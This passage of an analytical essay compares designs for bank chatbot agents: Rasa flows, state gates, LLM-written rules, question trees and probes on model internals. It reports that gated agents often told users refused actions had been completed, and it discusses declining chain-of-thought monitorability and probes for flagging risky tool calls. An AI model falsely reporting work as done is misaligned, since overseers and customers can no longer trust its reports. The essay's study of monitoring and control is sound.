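Suppose 20% of messages ask for something outside the list, and each one costs the bank 6 in a clerk's time, in the same units as its losses from errors. With confirmation questions, the assistant loses an average of 0.73 on each message it handles itself, so the average over all messages is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.78. An opaque agent that handled everything would serve the bank better if its average loss were below 1.78. If only 5% of messages fell outside the list, its loss would have to be below 0.99. The restriction therefore adds less to the bank's losses when people keep asking for the same few things. The percentages and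 the clerk's cost are invented, and the calculation assumes that the recogniser detects every out-of-scope request.

The bank could add more intents, but long lists are hard to maintain. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers struggle to keep track of several hundred intents, and that redefining one can change how the recogniser handles others. Customers tend to describe situations instead of tasks. "I lost my wallet" could be a request to block a card, replace it or do both. Customers also switch between tasks halfway through, and an assistant with 200 tasks has 19,900 possible pairs, too many to write a rule for each.

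### Rasa's commands and fixed flows

Bocklisch and colleagues work for Rasa, a company that makes software for building chatbots. Their design keeps hand-written rules in the middle but replaces the single intent with a short series of commands. For each task, a developer writes a "flow", which is a fixed list of steps. The flow for a money transfer asks for the recipient, asks for the amount and then makes the transfer. The system handles each message as follows:

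1. An LLM reads the conversation so far and the available flows, and translates the latest message into commands, usually one to three.
2. Ordinary code checks the commands and updates the state of the conversation.
3. If the customer has interrupted, corrected or cancelled something, the code adds a standard pattern for that situation.
4. The code runs the current flow until it needs another answer.

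If a customer transferring money writes, "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?", the LLM outputs `SetSlot(amount, 45)` and `StartFlow(check_balance)`. If she writes only "card", it outputs a `Clarify` command that lists the card-related flows, and the assistant asks which one she wants. The standard patterns cover interruptions in general, so developers don't need a rule for each pair of tasks.

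This design follows Wahde and Virgolin's rule, because readable steps determine what happens after the LLM interprets the request. But the LLM has more influence than a recogniser that picks one of three labels, because it can start several flows from one message and fill slots with values it infers from the conversation. Bocklisch and colleagues claim that a malicious user can't override the business logic, because no command can remove or modify a flow that is already running. That protects the steps of a flow, but a misleading message could still start the wrong flow or put the wrong amount in a slot, and the code would then transfer that amount. The bank would still need confirmation questions and limits on slots.

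Bocklisch and colleagues report that their design takes much less work than intent-based systems and handles conversations that are extremely hard for those systems. Rasa has an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison is with older chatbots, not with an agent that leaves everything to an LLM. *ADL* describes Rasa's sample banking bot, which covers a few well-defined jobs, including transfers, balances and blocking cards. The study is good evidence that fixed rules can support flexible conversation, but it doesn't measure how much a bank would lose by keeping them.

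### Structured agents against single-prompt agents

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) tested both kinds of agent on the same job. An operator teaches a robot arm by moving objects while the robot records, and the agent chooses one of six actions to tell the robot when each step starts and ends. One version had all its instructions in a single prompt. In the other, an LLM identified the action the operator meant, ordinary code checked whether the current state allowed it, and a second LLM call worded the reply.

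The test had 166 exchanges, including operator mistakes, vague replies and attempts to trick the agent. The published accuracies imply these totals for five of the eight model configurations:

| Model | Correct actions, single prompt | Correct actions, explicit states | Extra seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 83 | 93 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 101 | 154 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, answering directly | 121 | 149 | 3.7 |
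| Qwen3 14B, reasoning first | 149 | 152 | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 143 | 146 | 45.3 |

Explicit states helped LLaMA 3.1 8B a lot but made little difference to the models that already did well. In sessions with several series of demonstrations, GPT-OSS 20B chose 54 of 58 actions correctly without explicit states and 48 with them, while LLaMA 3.2 3B chose 10 correctly without them and 12 with them. The delays would be hard to accept in a spoken conversation, though faster hardware would shorten them. The code can check whether the robot may start recording now, but not whether the operator asked it to.

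Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, ran a larger test with longer tasks. An LLM agent manages a project, such as buying equipment, while a simulated user requests steps out of order, cancels one and asks for another to be redone. The agent succeeds only if it makes no mistake in a conversation of 44 turns. Zhang and colleagues kept the task and the model the same and changed only how the agent received the state of the project. These are the success rates for projects with ten steps:

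| What the agent receives | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for each request | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| An instruction, and a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist helped surprisingly little. In one conversation, the user mentioned a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. As with the imaginary bank's written policies, accurate text in the prompt didn't guarantee that the model would act on it.

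With reasoning, the gaps on these ten-step projects were so small that adjacent rows in the last column don't clearly differ. The gate's lead over plain instructions on Qwen3-235B also depends on a strict scoring rule, which counts a step as performed if the agent quotes the step's receipt while refusing to repeat the step. The advantage over the conversation alone is much more certain, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

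### Four other places for the black box

Wahde and Virgolin's rule puts the black box at the input. Four other designs put it somewhere else, and in the bank's case they would work like this:

| Design | What the black box does | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and checker | Suggests blocking a card | The tests that a suggestion must pass |
| Rule writer | Drafts the rules before customers use the assistant | The finished rules |
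| Question answerer | Answers questions such as "Did she ever receive the card?" | The questions, their order and each answer |
| Inspected agent | Reads the message and blocks the card | Its written reasoning, or signals from inside the network |

### Letting a checker accept or reject proposals

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo in 2024. They argue that LLMs can't plan reliably or check their own plans but are good at suggesting candidate plans. Separate programs, called critics, test each candidate and report its faults to the LLM, which tries again until the critics accept a plan or the system runs out of attempts. If the critics are correct, every accepted plan meets the requirements they check, however the LLM produced it.

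David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious version in the same year, called Guaranteed Safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it won't. A bank's checker could rely mostly on the bank's own records, but a checker for a system that designs medicines would need a model of the human body. A proof based on a bad model would guarantee very little. Dalrymple and colleagues presented this as a research programme, and the checkers in recent tests of LLM agents are far simpler.

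Zhang and colleagues' gate is one of these simple checkers. They also built a gate from the airline policy in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. This second gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% and reduced the share of conversations with a wrongful change to the records from 54% to 35%. The airline's rules permitted all the remaining wrongful changes, which were wrong in the way that blocking a card is wrong when the customer only wants to know where it is. The gate made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted actions that the rules forbid.

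A checker can also refuse correct actions. PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do something when a cue appears in text, such as passing on a message when a certain person is mentioned. Here an LLM had to judge whether the cue had appeared. When the gate enforced that judgement, the smaller model's success rate fell from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were correct.

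The gate also depends on an LLM to match each request to a step, much as the bank's core depends on its recogniser. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the users' requests, the share of correct matches fell only from 100% to just under 98%, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78% because a single error ruins a whole conversation. Agents that received an instruction for each request but had no gate did worse, falling from 92% to 58%, because they followed instructions for the wrong step. Agents that received only the conversation or the checklist did not get clearly worse, since neither depends on this matching.

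The choice among permitted actions remains opaque. A checker can confirm that a card belongs to the customer and that she has no open dispute. To confirm that she meant to report the card lost, it would have to read her message, which would require another recogniser. The checker also can't make the agent take an action that the agent failed to propose. The bank should also make refusals visible. In 70 of 86 cases where the gate refused an action by the smaller model, the agent's reply read as if the work had been done. Notifying the agent immediately of the refusal eliminated these false reports.

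### Having a black box write the rules

An LLM can instead write readable rules once, before deployment, and take no part in the decisions that follow. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, asked GPT-5.2 for Python rules to predict which startup founders would succeed. They used anonymous profiles of 4,500 founders, 9% of whom were successful. The LLM saw 120 profiles at a time and wrote 30 rules. A program kept the rules that passed statistical tests, and a simple linear model combined them. One rule checks whether a founder attended one of the world's top 50 universities and has already sold a company or taken one public. Anyone can read that rule and object that it favours people from elite universities.

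Of the founders the final rules selected, 37.5% had succeeded, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o judging the profiles directly. There are reasons to doubt the comparison. The paper's main score, F0.5, combines this precision with recall but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

The paper reports a recall of 16.3% for both the rules and GPT-4o, with F0.5 scores of 25.0% and 25.7% respectively. But the rules' precision of 37.5% and recall of 16.3% should give an F0.5 of about 29.8%. If 25.0% is correct, their recall was closer to 11%. Averaging over several test groups could explain part of the difference, but an error seems likely.

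Mahesh and colleagues also selected the rules using all 4,500 founders, including those they later used to test the combined model. This probably made the rules look better than they are. The rule with the strongest apparent effect, about experience in computer security, matched only 0.38% of founders, or about 17 people, which is below the minimum of 45 the team had set. These problems are at least easy to find because the rules are readable.

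In *LLM-AR* (2025), Chen, Ternasky and colleagues tried a similar approach on 6,000 founders, 10% of them successful. An LLM wrote if-then rules with probabilities, and a logic program called ProbLog applied them. The system's precision was 59.5%, compared with 49.5% for the best LLM that judged founders directly. When GPT-4o mini applied the rules instead of ProbLog, precision fell to 46.2%, though recall rose from 8.7% to 12.0%. This is some evidence that ProbLog applied the rules more faithfully than the LLM did. But with a recall of 8.7%, the ProbLog system missed more than nine in ten successful founders. Both studies concern startups and share four authors, so they provide little evidence about whether the method works elsewhere.

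In *From History to State* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote code that tracks an agent's progress through WebShop, a simulated online shop. After training on examples, the agent succeeded on 61.2% of its goals with this code and 62.2% with a hand-written tracker. Further training by trial and error raised success to 65.8% with the generated code and 76.8% with the hand-written tracker. In both cases a neural network chose the actions, and only the tracker was readable.

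Once the rules are fixed, the decision itself contains no black box. Why the LLM proposed these rules instead of others remains opaque, but this matters less if people test and approve each one. The inputs can also contain hidden judgements, as the bank's fraud score did and as the scores for "perseverance" and "risk tolerance" in Chen and colleagues' data did. The bank would still need a recogniser, because it receives ordinary sentences rather than the ready-made fields of a founder profile. Wahde and Virgolin already allow opaque methods during development, so a bank could combine this approach with theirs.

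### Asking a black box one question at a time

A readable procedure can also use an LLM at each step. In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) built decision trees that branch on plain yes-or-no questions. In a tree for diagnosing tuberculosis, one question might be whether the patient is coughing up blood. An LLM answers it from the patient's description of her symptoms, and the answer determines the next question. A typical decision takes about three questions.

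The method also learns the questions. It starts with a neutral one that says nothing about tuberculosis, sorts the training examples by the LLM's answers and measures how mixed each group is by

Gini impurity = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ²,

where *p*ₖ is the share of the group in class *k*. An evenly split group scores 0.5 and a pure one scores 0. The LLM then compares correctly and wrongly sorted examples, suggests what distinguishes them and rewrites the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the method keeps the question that separated the examples best.

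Grari and colleagues compared the trees with ordinary prompting and with readable models that use word counts and no LLM. The accuracies for methods that use an LLM are averages over four small models:

| Task | Tree of LLM-answered questions | Best prompting method | Best word-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or not | 72.8% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Spam or not | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Attempt to bypass an AI's safety rules or not | 93.4% | 91.4% | 96.8% |
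| Bank customer leaving or not | 65.2% | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| Positive or negative film review | 95.1% | 95.2% | 75.2% |

Splitting the decision into questions worked better than ordinary prompting in four tasks and almost as well in the fifth. The word-based models did best on two tasks, which supports Rudin's view that people should try simple models first, but they did badly on film reviews, where the same words can be sincere or ironic. Grari and colleagues point out that a condition on the weight of the word "nasal" is also much harder to follow than a question about a symptom.

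How the model reaches each answer is still opaque, but this design is an improvement when a person can check the answer against the text, as with a question about coughing up blood. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three answers in a typical path will be right about 86% of the time. The log will contain each answer for a reviewer to check. The bank could likewise distinguish lost cards from late ones by asking whether the customer ever had the card.

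Other questions ask the LLM to make a judgement instead of reporting a fact. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had LLMs answer legal questions by a standard procedure. The LLM lists criteria such as impartiality, compares their importance in pairs to obtain weights, and scores each possible answer:

total for an answer = Σⱼ (weight of criterion *j*) × (score on criterion *j*).

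A lawyer can check the sum in this procedure, but the LLM generates every number that goes into it. The procedure raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3% to as much as 81.7%, which would be five more correct answers on the final benchmark of 60 questions. Some versions made Mistral and Llama 3 noticeably less accurate.

Jansen and Pehlke (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*. They draw an "Explainability Barrier" between the LLM and the formal procedure above it, and try to move as much of the reasoning as possible into the procedure. In one of their designs, the LLM estimates how much two competitors would gain from each combination of strategies, and a program calculates which combinations are stable. The calculation is exact, but wrong estimates can lead it to recommend the wrong strategy. Wahde and Virgolin would not allow any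 of these designs, because the black box answers questions inside the core. Their objection is much stronger when the LLM sets the weight of a criterion than when it reports whether someone mentioned a cough.

### Inspecting an agent that decides for itself

The least restrictive design lets the LLM make every decision and gives people ways to inspect it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) uses a model's internal activity just before each step to predict whether the model needs to call a tool. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into many features that people can try to name. A linear classifier, called a probe, then makes the prediction from a weighted sum of these features, just as a linear text classifier does with words.

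The probe correctly classified whether a tool was needed in 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. In a separate replay, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. But it also raised a false alarm in 23% of the test steps that needed no tool, so a bank that reviewed every alarm would waste a lot of time.

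A second probe estimated how risky the next tool call would be. Its accuracy on GPT-OSS was 90.3%, but a program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. Unlike that program, the probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, but a bank couldn't rely on it as the only safeguard against dangerous actions.

Probes that used the raw activity were more accurate on the main test data, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can examine them. The features' names are still vague, such as "legal and formal language". Removing the ten most important features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in four of ten steps. This shows what the probe relies on, but Tatsat and Shater don't claim that the same features cause the agent's decision. The probe therefore gives a useful warning but doesn't explain why an agent blocked a card.

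Many LLMs also write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or another model can read it and stop a suspicious action. This check needs no access to the network's internals, but it works only if the text reflects what the model will do, a property researchers call monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A bank that relies on written reasoning could therefore lose some protection by switching to a more capable model, while the rule for lost cards would stay equally readable with any model.

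### Whether hand-built structure will keep losing

The strongest general argument against readable cores comes from the history of AI. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. If the same thing happens with agents, hand-written rules will hold them back more and more as tasks become longer and more open-ended.

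Some of the recent tests fit this pattern. With explicit states, Garcia and colleagues' best single-prompt agent got only three more of 166 actions right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning before it answered, completed all 32 test conversations without a checklist or gate when its written brief said that each step should happen only once. It completed only 16 when the brief left that sentence out. A capable model may therefore follow a rule without enforcement, provided the rule is stated in its instructions.

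Length is a separate problem from openness, and long conversations can favour a structured design. An agent that gets 98% of its turns right will complete only about 41% of 44-turn conversations without a mistake, if its errors are independent. If designers know the steps in advance, a program that tracks them can prevent many of those errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on business workflows and found that results varied when an agent repeated a task. In many of the failures, the agent gave a plausible reply but changed the records incorrectly.

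Learned systems have an advantage on open-ended tasks because nobody can list every cue that should prompt an action. On PM-Bench, a gate that enforced judgements about such cues made the weaker model perform worse. A readable core for research or general office work would have the same problem, since much of that work is deciding what the steps should be.

Defenders of readable cores reply that many consequential decisions are narrow and repeated. A bank blocks cards thousands of times a year, so it is worth writing the rule carefully and testing it. But it matters more whether the rules specify the right action. The rules of chess don't specify the best move, and learned systems beat hand-written ones there even though chess is also narrow and repeated. A bank's policy does specify what to do about a lost card, so no model, however much computing power it uses, can follow that policy better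 than a program that follows it every time. Predicting which startups will succeed is more like chess, because the rules are only guesses about the world and a better predictor can beat them.

The reply therefore applies to decisions where an organisation's policy determines the right answer, and only after the request has been interpreted. The tests that favour structure involve six robot actions, an airline's policy or projects of at most 18 known steps, mostly with small or mid-sized models. Sutton's examples involve games and perception, where success doesn't depend on following an organisation's policy. None of these studies compares a complete hand-written core with the strongest models of 2026 across everything a bank's customers ask for. Until someone makes that comparison, a bank could reasonably keep account closures under fixed rules and let an LLM agent answer questions where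 a mistake would do little harm.
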